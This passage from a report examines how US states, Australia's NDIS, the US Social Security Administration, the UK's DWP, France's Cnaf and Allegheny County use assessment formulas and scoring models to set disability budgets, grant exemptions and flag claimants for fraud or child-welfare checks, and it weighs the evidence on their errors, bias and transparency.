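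One obstacle was that the publisher of Idaho's replacement instrument, the Supports Intensity Scale, kept the user's manual confidential. A judge ruled in 2023 that participants needed either access to that information or a substitute, such as independent assessors trained to use the manual, as Idaho Business Review's *Federal judge makes ruling on Idaho Medicaid lawsuit* (2023) reported. Another option was to find a tool with no confidential material. Since 2024 a special master, a neutral expert who reports to the judge, has worked with both sides on a new system. In September 2025, 14 years after the cuts, the state was still giving the public updates on the choice of instrument. Any new formula may have less money to distribute, because home and community services were on the governor's list of possible Medicaid cuts in January 2026, States Newsroom reported.

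### Nebraska: when help from family lowers a budget

A dispute in Nebraska involves a mechanism absent from the other two cases. The state began using interRAI assessments for people with developmental disabilities in July 2025. The Nebraska Department of Health and Human Services' *Implementation and Use of Assessment Tools for Developmental Disability Waiver Participants Report* (2026) describes how the assessment answers place each person in a group with a case-mix index. An index of 1.0 means people in the group need an average amount of support. Tier thresholds then convert the index into a budget.

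Parents say the system lowers the tier of people who live with relatives because it treats the relatives' help as "informal support". Nancy Enstrom, 74, cares for her 51-year-old daughter at home while her husband works 80 to 90 hours a week. She said officials told her that her daughter would be in the advanced tier if she lived elsewhere (Bamer, 2026, *Mental health professionals highlight errors in Nebraska assessment for developmentally disabled*).

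There is a case for counting such help, because someone whose family cooks and washes for them needs fewer paid hours that week. But a formula that records only that the help exists treats a carer of 74 the same as one of 40, and the lower budget makes it harder for the older carer to continue. Kathy Rohloff, whose son fell two tiers, estimated that a state institution would cost about four times as much as care by parents.

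Carol Salber and Tori Sorensen, two mental health professionals with relatives in the programme, told a state advisory committee in September 2026 that officials had also made typing errors when they copied interRAI's index into their own table. They calculated that one such error could give one person nearly $68,000 too much and another the same amount too little. The department said it would review their findings.

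Nicholas Bessey, a man with developmental disabilities, sued the department in May 2026. He had received a high level of care for 14 years, and the new assessment cut his funding by 35% although his condition had not improved, according to Legal Aid of Nebraska's *Nebraskan with Disabilities, Backed by Four Nonprofits, Sues State Over New Disabilities* (2026). His lawyers argue that the state relied on secret criteria and never explained the cut. In October the Disability Alliance of Nebraska asked the governor to replace two senior health officials, as Reyes (2026) reported in *Nebraska disability advocates call for major change to DHHS over assessment frustrations*.

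### The argument from consistency

States defend these formulas mainly by arguing that people with the same needs should get the same help. Arkansas officials said that leaving the decision to nurses had invited favouritism and arbitrary results, though beneficiaries replied that the state had no evidence of this. When the ban on RUGs left Arkansas without a method, an official wrote that the federal Medicaid agency would not approve "a subjective methodology such as professional discretion", the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported.

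Nebraska's department faults its previous instrument because a person's support team decided whether to ask for a new assessment. Families had a reason to ask when needs grew but not when they shrank, so some people probably kept larger budgets than they needed. Everyone now has an assessment every year. Of the first 4,570 people assessed, 53% stayed in the same tier, 24% moved up and 17% moved down. Between 2018 and 2024, 77% of reassessments had led to no change and 10% to a cut.

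The department concludes that the two instruments produce broadly similar results. But movement between tiers doesn't show whether either instrument matched budgets to needs, because equal numbers of people could move up and down and all still receive the wrong budget.

A formula also produces inconsistent results when the answers entered into it are inconsistent. De Liban said that the same people got very different scores from different assessments while their condition stayed the same, although Fries said studies suggest this seldom happens. In Salber's example from Nebraska, the children's version of the instrument put a young person in the basic tier, and a year later the adult version put the same person in the advanced tier with no major change in health. The Nebraska department wants staff in different regions to interpret the questions more consistently, and has written manuals for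 this purpose. Supervisors also check every assessment that leads to a cut.

Even if the answers were perfectly consistent, the hours of care would still depend on the state's budget. RUGs sets the proportions between tiers, so that the highest might get three times as much help as the lowest, but the state decides how many hours that means. If the lowest tier gets 12 hours a week, the highest gets 36. If a shortage of money reduces the lowest to 8, the highest falls to 24 under the same formula. Vincent Mor, a health policy professor at Brown University and a member of interRAI, said that the amount of care is as much a political matter as an administrative one. Officials can therefore present a budget cut as the result of a measurement, and a better assessment tool would not help the people affected.

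Money is limited, though, so if nobody's hours can be cut, someone else has to go without. Nebraska introduced its system during a push to clear a long waiting list. Flatwater Free Press' *Benefits slashed* reported that nearly 600 people had their funding cut, including a man who lost his one-to-one support at his day programme and now watched from the side while others bowled. It also reported that 717 more people had gained access to services. Tony Green, who runs the state's disability division, refused to pause the cuts pending an outside review because the state would have to keep paying for the increases.

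Fries did not defend the way Arkansas used his algorithm. He says he advises states to let existing clients keep their hours, or to change them gradually, and to give staff some room to adjust the results, but that Arkansas ignored this advice. He does defend the algorithm's complexity, comparing it to a washing machine, which people can use without understanding how it works.

Claimants' lawyers reject that view. Richard Eppink of the ACLU of Idaho argues that people have to be able to understand what a machine did to them. The owner of a washing machine can see whether the clothes are clean, but Jacobs could not tell from her reduced hours that the software had used the wrong calculation, and neither could the department until its own expert witness checked.

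### Lawsuits as evidence

A researcher outside the agency would probably not have found most of these faults. Idaho's discarded records and Arkansas's coding error became known because courts could compel disclosure and lawyers could question the people responsible. In Arkansas, unlike in the experiments on language models, a known error in a system already in use changed the hours of care that real people received.

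Lawsuits are a poor guide to how common such errors are, because people tend to sue, and lawyers to take their cases, when the cuts are severe and the facts are strong. Appeal results are not much better. At one point in Arkansas, nine of 196 people who had appealed had won (about 5%), mostly on procedural grounds. In Idaho's reconsideration process, the success rate was 62%. The formulas probably did not differ in quality by that much, and success also depended on who reviewed the case and what they could change. Even a successful appeal leaves the algorithm unchanged for the next person, as Tech Policy Press points out.

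A court case can lead to a reliable count for some coding errors. Fries's figure of 19% covers the whole programme, because an analyst with everyone's answers can run two versions of the software and compare the results. That method cannot count people like the amputee, whose answers were themselves misleading, or show how many hours anyone needed. Dobbs's 56 hours were a nurse's judgement, but 56 was also the programme's limit, so she might have needed more.

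Nebraska's outside review, which Green expects in spring 2027, will examine the reliability and validity of the assessments and budget tiers. The state has said that the review will analyze existing assessment and budget data. Reviewers could find a typing error in the index table from that data, but they would have to visit some of the people and reassess them to find needs that the questions missed.

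## Parliamentary evidence: Australia's computed disability budgets

Nebraska's outside review will arrive after people have already lost funding. Australia also plans to calculate disability budgets from standard assessments, but it has not started, so critics have been able to object in advance, mainly in parliamentary inquiries and government consultations.

The National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS) funds support for Australians with a significant and permanent disability, whatever their income. About one disabled person in ten qualifies, according to *Unveiling algorithmic power* (van Toorn and Scully, 2023), a study of automation in the scheme. Each participant has a plan with a budget. Staff at the National Disability Insurance Agency (NDIA) currently build that budget from the cost of individual supports, often using reports from the participant's own doctors and therapists.

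### Laws, proposals and current practice

Parliament changed the NDIS Act in 2024 to allow a new kind of plan, whose budget is calculated by a fixed method from an assessment of support needs. Eight rules must supply the details. The government first planned to start in mid-2026. Its public consultation on four of the rules then received 1,518 responses, according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *NDIS Rules* (2026). Many people wanted to know more about the assessment and the budget method, which those four rules did not cover. The government postponed the start to April 2027 and consulted on the other four rules from August to October.

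On 19 August 2026 Parliament passed another Act on the scheme. The NDIA's *Securing the NDIS for future generations* (2026) lists two changes that took effect that month. Only participants and their representatives can now ask for an early reassessment of a plan, and the minister can set maximum prices for support. The bill also covered automated administrative decisions, according to Medical Marketing Group's *NDIS Future Generations Bill 2026* (2026), a summary for service providers.

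| Status in early December 2026 | What it includes |
|---|---|
| Law | The 2024 changes that allow the new plans; the 2026 limits on early reassessment and the minister's power over prices |
| Proposed | The rules for assessments and budgets; a start for adults in April 2027, with all participants moved by December 2030 |
| In use | The existing planning process; simulated assessments with volunteers |

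The existing process can also rely on incomplete information. The Justice and Equity Centre's *Submission on new framework planning NDIS Rules* (2026) objects that the NDIA records medical diagnoses and uses them to determine funding, but the notices it sends to participants list only broad categories of impairment. A participant might therefore never learn that the NDIA has recorded a diagnosis incorrectly.

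### From a conversation to a budget

The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *New Framework Planning Rules* (2026), the August consultation paper, describes the planned process. A trained NDIA employee meets the participant, who can bring a relative or advocate, and works through up to three sets of questions:

- The core assessment covers 12 areas of life, such as mobility, self-care and communication, and records how often the person needs support and how much. It uses a modified form of version 6 of the Instrument for the Classification and Assessment of Support Needs, or I-CAN.
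- A questionnaire about circumstances asks about the person's home, work, equipment and help from family or friends.
- Some people also have one or more of 23 targeted assessments, for needs such as home modifications or wound care.

Assessors then follow written instructions to turn the answers into a list of the types of support the person needs. Before most targeted assessments, the assessor checks whether the participant has a relevant report from a health professional. If Ruth lived in Australia and no therapist had written about her front steps, she might not get the assessment that could lead to a ramp.

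The budget method divides support into 18 categories. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *New framework planning*, a fact sheet on budgets, sets out five ways to fund them:

| How the method sets the amount | Example |
|---|---|
| Estimated hours multiplied by an hourly price | Help at home |
| Level of need relative to other participants, converted into a budget | Therapy |
| A quote or benchmark price | Home modifications |
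| An amount fixed by policy | Private transport |
| One amount for everyone who qualifies | Specialised driving lessons |

The method reduces the budget for help at home according to how often relatives or friends provide unpaid help and how long they are likely to continue. Suppose Ruth needs 24 hours of help a week and her sister provides two hours each weekday. That leaves 14 paid hours, which at an invented price of $70 an hour would cost $50,960 a year. If the assessor recorded the sister's help as daily, the method would subtract 14 hours instead of 10, and Ruth's budget would fall to $36,400 a year, under a plan that can last up to five years.

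The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *NDIS rules public consultation new framework planning how feedback was actioned* (2026) records that respondents to the first consultation asked the government not to replace funded support with informal care. Considering how long a relative can keep providing care might address the Nebraska parents' objection about older carers, but only if the method gives the answer enough weight. As of August, the department had not published the calculations but had promised details later in the year.

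The department proposes a default amount for support outside the home, instead of letting an official choose the amount. This would prevent two officials from giving similar people different amounts. It could also give the same amount to someone who needs company on a weekly shopping trip and someone who needs company every day.

### What staff and reviewers may change

A delegate, the NDIA official who approves a plan, will check that the assessment report is complete and review the calculated budget, but NDIA staff must follow the budget method. *NDIS Computer-Generated Plans*, a guide for participants from the company Carevo, cites a Guardian Australia report that staff would only be able to accept the calculated budget or request a new assessment. The Guardian based its report on documents and staff briefings from late 2025.

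A participant who disagrees with the result can ask for an internal review and then go to the Administrative Review Tribunal. According to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Reviews and appeals under the new way of planning (from mid-2026)* (2026), reviewers will consider whether the assessment captured the person's needs and whether the delegate applied the method correctly. They can also examine restrictions on how the person uses the money. If they doubt the assessment, they can order a new one to replace all or part of it. The new assessment may find that the person needs less support, which could deter some people from asking for a review.

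Suppose the assessment accurately records that Ruth needs help with dressing every day. The method allows 40 minutes for this, but it takes her an hour. Neither the assessor nor the delegate has made a mistake, and the tribunal must apply the same rules as the delegate, so a reviewer probably could not add the missing 20 minutes. The federal court in Idaho, by contrast, could rule on the formula itself.

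### Evidence that the instrument works

The department describes its assessment method as "structured, reliable and independently validated". The August paper cites no study to support this description and does not list the disabilities or age groups for which the instrument has been tested.

An independent researcher challenged the scientific basis of I-CAN version 6 in submission 1567 to a Senate inquiry on the 2026 bill. Weisenberger (2026), in *I-CANnot. Is the computer algo replacing the clinician up to the task?*, draws on the submission and an anonymous tip to report that nobody has properly validated or independently reviewed the planned tool. The tool might also meet the legal definition of a medical device, but the government has not asked the medicines regulator to approve it. SBS's *Minister urged to 'come clean' on NDIS changes* reported, however, that the minister, Jenny McAllister,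 called the tool "world-leading".

Part of the difficulty is that there are two instruments. The Centre for Disability Studies' *I CAN v6 Support Needs Assessments FAQs* (2025) explains that trained practitioners use version 6, which the centre owns, for clinical work and service planning. The NDIS will use a customised version with the added questionnaire about circumstances, and the centre states that the two "are not the same". Evidence about the original would be relevant to the NDIS version but might not fully apply to it, because changing the questions or who asks them can change the answers.

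Rare Voices Australia's *RVA Submission NDIS New Framework Planning Rules* (2026) found no published evidence that the NDIS version is reliable, is fair or predicts needs adequately. Amaze (2026), an autism organisation, objected in March that nobody had tested it with autistic people for validity, accessibility or cultural safety. The Australian Autism Alliance's *Needs Assessment Process Systems Validation and Fit for Person* (2026) called for independent checks of the whole process before and after it starts.

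Good evidence for the questions would not be enough to justify using the answers to set budgets. An instrument is valid for a purpose if its results support the conclusions people draw from them. If two assessors agreed that Ruth needs daily help with dressing, and a therapist who watched her confirmed it, that would support using the instrument to describe her needs. Setting her budget requires further evidence on how many minutes the help takes, what an hour of it costs where she lives and whether her sister can continue helping. As with care bands, an allowance that is right on average can still be too low for some people.

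The NDIA carried out more than 10,000 desktop exercises to test the process before it began live tests with a first group of 30 participants (NDIA, *Participants are shaping a new way of planning for the NDIS*). Simulated assessments with volunteers run from July to December 2026 (NDIA, *Help test the new way of planning*, 2026). The department wants the tests to show whether the calculated amounts suit people's needs and whether people with similar needs get similar budgets.

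But the NDIA tells volunteers that they will not receive a report, budget or results, so they can say whether a question made sense but not whether the money would have been enough. Similar budgets for similar people wouldn't show that the money was enough either, since two people who each need 14 hours could both get 10.

### The case for a standard assessment

The government has a reasonable case against the current system. There is no standard way to record a participant's support needs, which the department blames for inconsistent decisions and tribunal disputes. Participants find reports slow and expensive to obtain, according to the NDIA's *Changes to the NDIS*. People who can afford more reports may also make a stronger case, whatever their needs.

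A longer file does not ensure a better decision. According to *I Cannot With This I-CAN Plan*, by commongrounddisability, Rebecca Falkingham, then head of the NDIA, told a Senate committee in February 2025 that "my staff can't read the 280-page reports that they get". A shorter, standard record could help an overworked official find the steps at Ruth's front door, if somebody had asked about them. But most targeted assessments will still depend on professional reports, so people with complex needs may gain the least from this part of the reform.

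The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *NDIS Reforms Consultation Hub* (2026) attributes rising costs partly to "plan inflation" and lists slower growth as one of the government's aims. A fall in average budgets could therefore count as a success for the government even if some of the cuts were wrong, although the aim does not make the assessment inaccurate.

### Facts the assessment may leave out

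People with Disability Australia (PWDA) at first welcomed the choice of I-CAN as a move away from a clinical view of disability. In September 2025, PWDA shared its members' concerns about the tool and insisted that the government use it only as part of a broader process. Other organisations have named specific facts that a standard assessment could miss.

Emerge Australia's *Submission on NDIS Access Changes* (2026) describes post-exertional malaise, a delayed worsening of symptoms after even minor effort that is a core feature of ME/CFS and common in long COVID. Someone might get through an assessment and then spend days in bed, which the assessor would not see. The submission concerns eligibility for the scheme, but an assessment used to set a budget could miss the same effect. Rare Voices Australia raises a similar concern about conditions that fluctuate or get worse over time, since a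 plan may last for years.

Carers Australia's *Submission to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing on NDIS Rules* (2026) supports the intent of the reform but asks for rules that explicitly include unpaid carers in assessments, to reduce errors. Ruth's sister, for instance, could correct the record of which days she helps. The current proposal lets participants bring a relative but doesn't require the assessor to ask one.

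These organisations represent people who know the conditions well, so their submissions are a useful guide to what the NDIA should test. The submissions cannot show how often the assessment will miss these facts, because nobody has yet received a budget based on it.

### The plan dropped in 2021

An earlier government proposed "independent assessments", in which contracted health professionals would have questioned participants using standard instruments. A program would have combined each person's score with their age, type of disability and other data, and placed them in one of 400 profiles. The result would have helped determine whether someone qualified and how much money they received. An NDIA official told van Toorn and Scully that the algorithm "spits out what the budget should be". With almost 500,000 participants at the time, each profile would have contained about 1,250 people on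 average.

Ministers argued that standard assessments would reduce regional differences and the "sympathy bias" of officials. A parliamentary committee held eight hearings in 2021 and received 376 submissions. The disability and community organisations that gave evidence all opposed the plan, and the government abandoned it that year.

Bruce Bonyhady, the scheme's first chair, called the plan "roboplanning", after the robodebt programme that had wrongly demanded money from welfare recipients. He pointed out that many people cannot give a simple yes or no when asked whether they can dress independently. A witness from remote Western Australia described a question about washing fruit, which made little sense for families who picked it from their gardens, and another about taking off shoes indoors, although most of the children there didn't wear any. A "no" to either question would have shown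 nothing about what the person could do.

Van Toorn and Scully analysed the committee's evidence and interviewed eight people in 2022. Five came from disability organisations, two were current or former NDIA staff, and one had worked for both. The critics feared that a score of bodily functioning would misrepresent disabled people by leaving out relationships, poverty, violence and physical barriers, and that support would be misallocated as a result.

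Van Toorn and Scully write that misrepresentation "invariably" has this result, but their evidence cannot support that claim. The planned system never set budgets across the scheme. About 4,270 people took part in pilots, but the study relies on disability organisations' reports of their members' experiences and does not compare anyone's budget with an independent assessment of need. The study is better evidence of what disabled people expected to go wrong and why they did not trust the plan.

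The 2026 proposal addresses some of the earlier objections. It no longer uses the 400 profiles, NDIA employees will carry out the assessments, and the questions cover support needs and personal circumstances as well as health. Whether these changes produce more suitable budgets depends largely on the method that converts the answers into money.

### What to measure once budgets are issued

The most useful test would compare the calculated budgets with independent judgements of need. Before seeing a participant's budget, a therapist could visit the home, speak to carers and estimate the hours of support required. The NDIA could do this for a random sample of participants, plus extra people from small groups, such as those with rare diseases. A second NDIA assessor could also question some of the same people to show how much a budget depends on which assessor asks the questions. The results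 should count shortfalls separately from overpayments.

The new method is being introduced gradually, so if the NDIA chose at random who moved first, researchers could also compare those people with others still waiting. Comparing budgets only before and after the move would be misleading, because the NDIA announced separate reductions to some budgets over the following 12 months in *Changes to support budgets from 1 October* (2026). Suppose the share of people who go without essential help rises from 10% to 14% among those who move, and from 10% to 13% among those who wait. The new method would then account for about one percentage point of the four-point increase among those who move.

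The NDIA's *Quarterly Report Q1 2026–27* (2026) already covers average budgets, reviews, tribunal cases and complaints. These figures alone would be weak evidence of whether budgets are adequate. Spending can fall because a town has no support workers, as it did for Lena, and few people may win appeals if reviewers cannot question the method. The NDIA would also need to ask participants what help they went without, and ask carers how many more hours they now work.

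## Audits and official records: eligibility checks and fraud flags

Australia's new assessment will set budgets for people the NDIA has already accepted into the scheme. Other agencies use software earlier, to help decide who counts as disabled, or later, to choose which recipients to investigate. Most of the evidence about these systems comes from the agencies' own documents, audits and lawsuits.

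### Fast-track decisions at the US Social Security Administration

The Social Security Administration (SSA) pays benefits to Americans whose disabilities prevent them from supporting themselves through work. The National Academy of Social Insurance's *Phase One Report* (2025) describes strict eligibility rules, a decision process with many steps, and millions of claims a year. SSA uses software to select some claims for faster decisions.

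The Social Security Administration's (SSA) Quick Disability Determinations programme uses a predictive model to screen new applications for claims that are very likely to succeed and for which medical evidence is readily available (SSA, *Quick Disability Determinations (QDD)*). Another programme, Compassionate Allowances, uses software to compare the conditions an applicant reports with a list of severe conditions, and staff can also add a case by hand (SSA, *Compassionate Allowances (CAL) and Quick Disability Determinations (QDD) Fast-Track Processes*, 2023). The list grew to 314 conditions in August 2026, and more than 1.2 million people have won benefits through the programme, according to SSA figures reported by Allsup (2026), a company that represents claimants.

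In both programmes, the software moves some claims into a faster queue, but an examiner still decides them. Claims it doesn't select go through the ordinary process. SSA can approve some fast-track cases in days instead of months, so an applicant whose case the software misses waits longer and may lose months of income.

Suppose two men have the same advanced cancer. One attends a large hospital that sends its records to SSA electronically. The other got his diagnosis at a small clinic that has since closed. A model that favours readily available evidence will tend to select the first man for quick approval. This is partly reasonable, because an examiner cannot approve a claim quickly without evidence, but people with patchy medical care may also wait longest for benefits.

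The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, found in 2017 that misspelled or incorrect information in an application could cause the Compassionate Allowances software to miss a listed condition or select claims it should not have.

SSA also has a tool for examiners already working on a claim. ACT-IAC's *Intelligent Medical Language Analysis Generation (IMAGEN)* describes software that analyses the text of an applicant's health records and organizes medical visits, reports and test results so examiners can find relevant passages. It resembles the evidence-gathering tools that Newman-Griffis and colleagues imagined, and like them it cannot find information that was never recorded.

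Published error rates for these tools are hard to find, and the Social Security Administration (SSA) may not have measured some of the effects itself. Its Office of the Inspector General audited a contract under which the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory analysed the agency's disability process. The office recommended that SSA set up metrics to show whether the work it had put into practice was making disability programmes more efficient and accurate, and it lists that recommendation as still open. Outsiders cannot easily test this themselves. In a 2026 catalogue entry for the data behind its quick decisions, SSA warns that the information could give some people an unfair advantage. Secrecy may stop applicants from copying phrases that improve their chances with the model, but it also prevents researchers from checking which disabilities the model tends to miss.

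### Searching medical bills for "medically frail" people

An applicant waiting for SSA's decision may depend on Medicaid, which is about to become harder to keep. A 2025 law requires 44 states to make many adults work, volunteer or do other approved activities to stay covered. The rule takes effect on 1 January 2027, though states may start sooner. KFF's *The Medical Frailty Exemption from Medicaid Work Requirements* (2026) explains that the law exempts "medically frail" people, including those who are blind or disabled, those whose disability limits a daily activity such as washing, and those with a substance use disorder, a disabling mental disorder, or a serious or complex medical condition.

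States must look for these people in Medicaid claims, the coded bills that doctors, hospitals and pharmacies submit, before asking anyone for documents. The search can use only the previous 12 months of claims. If it finds enough evidence, the state can exempt the person automatically. Otherwise, the person may have to fill in a form, send records or get a doctor's statement, and an eligibility worker may have to judge the result.

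Many states had expected to match claims against a list of diagnoses. In KFF's *An Early Look at Policy Decisions*, a survey from before the federal rule came out, ten states had already chosen both diagnosis and service codes. On 1 June 2026, CMS, the federal Medicaid agency, added a requirement that a person's condition must also significantly impair their ability to work or do the other activities, which a diagnosis alone cannot prove. In *New Federal Medicaid Work Reporting Requirements Rule Threatens Coverage for Vulnerable Americans* (2026), Georgetown CCF calls this an "eleventh hour" addition and expects fewer people to qualify because of it.

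Claims do not record whether someone can work. CMS suggests that states could use an algorithm to calculate a severity score from claims, or combine diagnoses with evidence such as hospital stays, prescriptions and equipment. Both approaches use the care someone received to estimate how ill they are, then use that estimate to judge whether they can work, and either step can introduce errors.

If Ruth were on Medicaid in one of these states, the search could easily miss her. Her spinal injury is stable, and she got her wheelchair three years ago, outside the 12-month window. Her only recent visit was for an infection, and the clinic coded it that way. KFF expects claims to be poor at identifying functional limitations like hers and behavioural health conditions. New applicants have no claims, and some providers leave out a diagnosis or use codes that are not on the state's list.

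In an invented county, 1,000 people meet the definition of medically frail:

| What the claims contain | People |
|---|---|
| No claims, because the person is new to Medicaid | 150 |
| No care in the past 12 months | 150 |
| Recent care, but no diagnosis on the state's list | 200 |
| A listed diagnosis, but too little care to suggest a severe problem | 200 |
| Enough evidence for an automatic exemption | 300 |

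The search has a sensitivity of 30%, so it misses 700 of the 1,000 people it should find. Those 700 have to prove their case or meet the work requirement. If 630 of them manage it, 70 wrongly lose coverage. If only 350 manage it because the letters are confusing and doctors are slow to reply, 350 wrongly lose coverage, five times as many with the same search. Anyone who loses Medicaid also stops producing claims, so the search may find nothing when they apply again.

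A poor search is better than none because it spares 300 people the paperwork, but the fallback matters for everyone it misses. CHCS's *Data and Analytic Approaches for Medical Frailty Exemptions* advises states to ask screening questions when people enrol, use data at renewal, and request documents only when the data are inadequate. During 2027, states that have no reliable information can accept a person's own statement, but from 2028 they can accept it only once in an enrolment period. States must check again at least every 12 months, even for people whose disability will not change.

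Doctors may not supply the missing information. KFF reports that when New Hampshire tried a work requirement, primary care doctors often resisted signing forms that declared their patients unable to work. CMS can also audit a state's list of conditions and penalize the state for exempting people on too little evidence, which gives cautious officials a reason to keep their search for exempt people narrow.

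States Newsroom's *States gird for new Medicaid ‘medically frail’ rule* (2026) reports that state Medicaid agencies worried in July that many sick and disabled people would lose coverage. CBPP (2026), a research group that opposes the requirement, expects many who qualify to "fall through the cracks". Both are forecasts, since the national start date was still weeks away in early December 2026 and no national count of wrongful losses could yet exist. Digital Government Hub's *Medical Frailty Exemptions* (2026) presents criteria that Harvard researchers developed for finding medically frail people in claims. Before people lose coverage, states could compare the results of any such criteria with interviews to estimate what share of medically frail people the criteria identify.

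### The UK's fraud model for benefit advances

Universal Credit is the main British benefit for working-age people with low incomes. New claimants usually wait weeks for their first payment, so they can ask for an advance and repay it later. Since 2021 the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has used a machine-learning model to score these requests for fraud risk. High-risk requests go to an employee, who reviews the evidence and approves or declines the advance. The employee also receives some requests chosen at random, and does not know which ones the model picked.

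DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), a fairness assessment, covers requests from April 2024 to March 2025. It compares how often the model referred people in different groups to an employee, and how often those referrals were "correct", meaning that the employee declined the advance. A ratio of 1 means that the two groups had the same result:

| Group | Comparison group | Likelihood of referral | Likelihood that a referral was correct |
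|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 55 to 65 | Aged 35 to 44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| Reported an illness | Reported no illness | 0.37 | 0.55 |

DWP treats a result as good if the model refers a group more often and is right about it more often, or does both less often. The model met that test for people who reported an illness, because it did both less often. It failed for people aged 55 to 65, whom it referred more often but was right about less often. DWP decided to retrain the model.

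The test is too easy to pass. Suppose the model refers 200 of every 10,000 single claimants, and employees decline 80 and approve 120. DWP's ratios then imply that for every 10,000 couples the model refers 166, of whom employees decline 16 and approve 150. Couples pass DWP's test, yet the model stops more couples than single claimants for nothing. (This holds as long as employees decline more than about a fifth of the single claimants whom the model refers.)

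With the same starting numbers, the model refers 74 out of 10,000 people who reported an illness for a check, and employees decline 16 and approve 58. An approved claimant who reported an illness is therefore about half as likely to have been checked as one who reported none. But 78% of the checks on people who reported an illness end in approval, compared with 60% for others, so an employee should be slower to suspect them.

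None of this measures how the model treats disabled people. The claim form asks about "disabilities, illnesses, or ongoing conditions", and someone with a temporary illness could answer yes, so DWP warns against using the answers as a measure of disability. Claimants can also answer optional equality questions, but too few of the people the model flagged did so to reach the 70% response rate that DWP requires for an analysis. Age was the only legally protected characteristic that DWP could test.

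An earlier internal analysis did find a statistically significant disparity by disability, as well as by age, marital status and nationality, according to Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*. The Public Law Project, a legal charity, obtained the analysis through a freedom of information request. According to Computing's *AI bias uncovered in UK welfare system*, DWP withheld details that would have shown how the model affected disabled claimants, because it thought fraudsters could use them. Without the size or direction of the disability disparity, nobody outside DWP can compare it with the 2025 results.

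DWP has also withheld other details. Trendall (2026) reported in *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* that DWP's official record of the model leaves 17 fields blank, including how much data the model uses and how DWP collects it. Amnesty International told a parliamentary committee that DWP may have built systems that nobody can test for discrimination. The IMA, a watchdog for the rights of EU citizens in the UK, saw classified material and accepted DWP's assurance that nationality is not a risk factor in the model (IMA, 2026). It could not publish the details, and its conclusion does not cover disability.

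DWP defends the model by saying that an employee always makes the decision and that the model finds fraud about three times as often as random checks would. The alternative, asking every claimant for full evidence before paying an advance, would slow down everybody. Among requests that the model flagged and an employee approved, the median delay was one day, compared with none for requests that no fraud control flagged. A claimant who is refused an advance can apply again, and the refusal does not automatically end their main claim.

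These are good reasons to prefer a targeted check to a universal one, but the gain looks small. Over three years, employees declined about 7,000 requests that the model had flagged, which saved less than £5 million. DWP paid £800 million in advances in 2024–25 alone. The department told Trendall's publication that the model was "cutting-edge technology", but did not say whether the savings had covered its cost.

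### France's score for benefit recipients

France's family benefits agency, the Caisse nationale des allocations familiales (Cnaf), pays an allowance for disabled adults, the *allocation aux adultes handicapés* (AAH), alongside family and housing benefits. It scores recipients on information in their files to help choose whom its inspectors check. The digital rights group La Quadrature du Net obtained the source code of two older versions of the formula and reported in 2023 that receiving the AAH while working raised a person's score, as did low income and unemployment.

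The older formula predicted overpayments, which are not necessarily fraud. A disabled person in an ordinary job has to report earnings every few months, and the allowance changes with them. Each report is another chance for the recipient or the agency to make a mistake. The formula could therefore correctly predict more errors in disabled workers' payments, but the reporting rules would be the cause. Inspecting those workers more often would find more errors, and if Cnaf trained a later version of the formula on those results, the workers' higher scores would appear justified.

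In October 2024, La Quadrature du Net and 14 other organizations, including the disability association APF France handicap, asked the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to annul a decision by the agency's director. Under French law, the director's failure to reply to them counted as a decision. They argue, among other things, that targeting single-parent families discriminates on the basis of sex. The coalition has since grown to 25 organizations and wants the court to ban the scoring. France's public rights ombudsman, the Défenseur des droits, sent the court an opinion that, according to La Quadrature du Net, confirms serious discrimination.

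On 15 January 2026, Cnaf published a new version of its algorithm, which it presents as more transparent. According to a February filing by La Quadrature du Net (2026), Cnaf was still defending the secrecy of the source code in court five days later and did not mention the new version. Findings about the older versions may not apply to the new one, and a disability audit would have to start again.

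Cnaf reports that its local offices carried out 29.2 million checks in 2025 and detected €508.8 million of fraud, up from €449.2 million in 2024. Those totals do not show how many disabled recipients were checked although their payments were correct, or had their payments stopped while they looked for documents.

### When using public services counts as a risk

In the Medicaid search, people can miss out on an exemption because their files contain too little information. Detailed files can also cause harm if the agency has them for only some people.

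Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, began using the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in 2016. When someone reports possible child abuse or neglect, the tool uses county records about the family to produce a score from 1 to 20. The score reflects the predicted chance that the child will enter foster care within two years. Call screeners and their supervisors then decide whether to investigate.

Virginia Eubanks, a political scientist, argued in *Automating Inequality* (2018) that these records cover poorer families in far more detail than richer ones. Suppose two hypothetical mothers, Maya and Helen, both have bipolar disorder and see a therapist every week. The county has a record of Maya's therapy because Medicaid pays for it, but no record of Helen's, which is covered by private insurance. If neighbours report both families for the same reason, the tool may count Maya's treatment as a sign of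 risk but not Helen's. The county would then investigate Maya more readily, and the investigation would add to her file.

Maya could avoid this only by giving up her therapy, which would help neither her nor her child. Collecting more records about her would not remove the disparity either, because the missing records are Helen's, and adding those would mean monitoring more families.

The tool predicts foster care placement, which reflects decisions by officials and judges as well as danger to a child. If they have removed children from disabled parents too readily, the tool will predict that they will do so again.

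The tool's developers and the county reply that a score never removes a child from home, and that a person decides whether to investigate. Call screeners could already look up many of the same records, but had no consistent way to weigh them. When the Associated Press asked about disability in 2023, the county answered that such information can help predict outcomes and that disabled parents may well need extra support. That may be true, but needing support is different from endangering a child, and an investigation is a frightening way to be offered help. The county's answer also doesn't address the uneven records. Even if treatment for bipolar disorder did predict foster care, the tool could count it in Maya's score but not in Helen's.

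Human review reduced one measured disparity. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) estimated that following the score alone would have produced a 20-percentage-point gap between the rates at which the county investigated reports about Black and white children. The workers' actual decisions produced a 9-point gap. The workers corrected far more of the bias than the doctors in the study by Obermeyer and colleagues did. The comparison covered race, so it does not show whether workers also give a parent like Maya the benefit of the doubt.

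### From a flag to a lost payment

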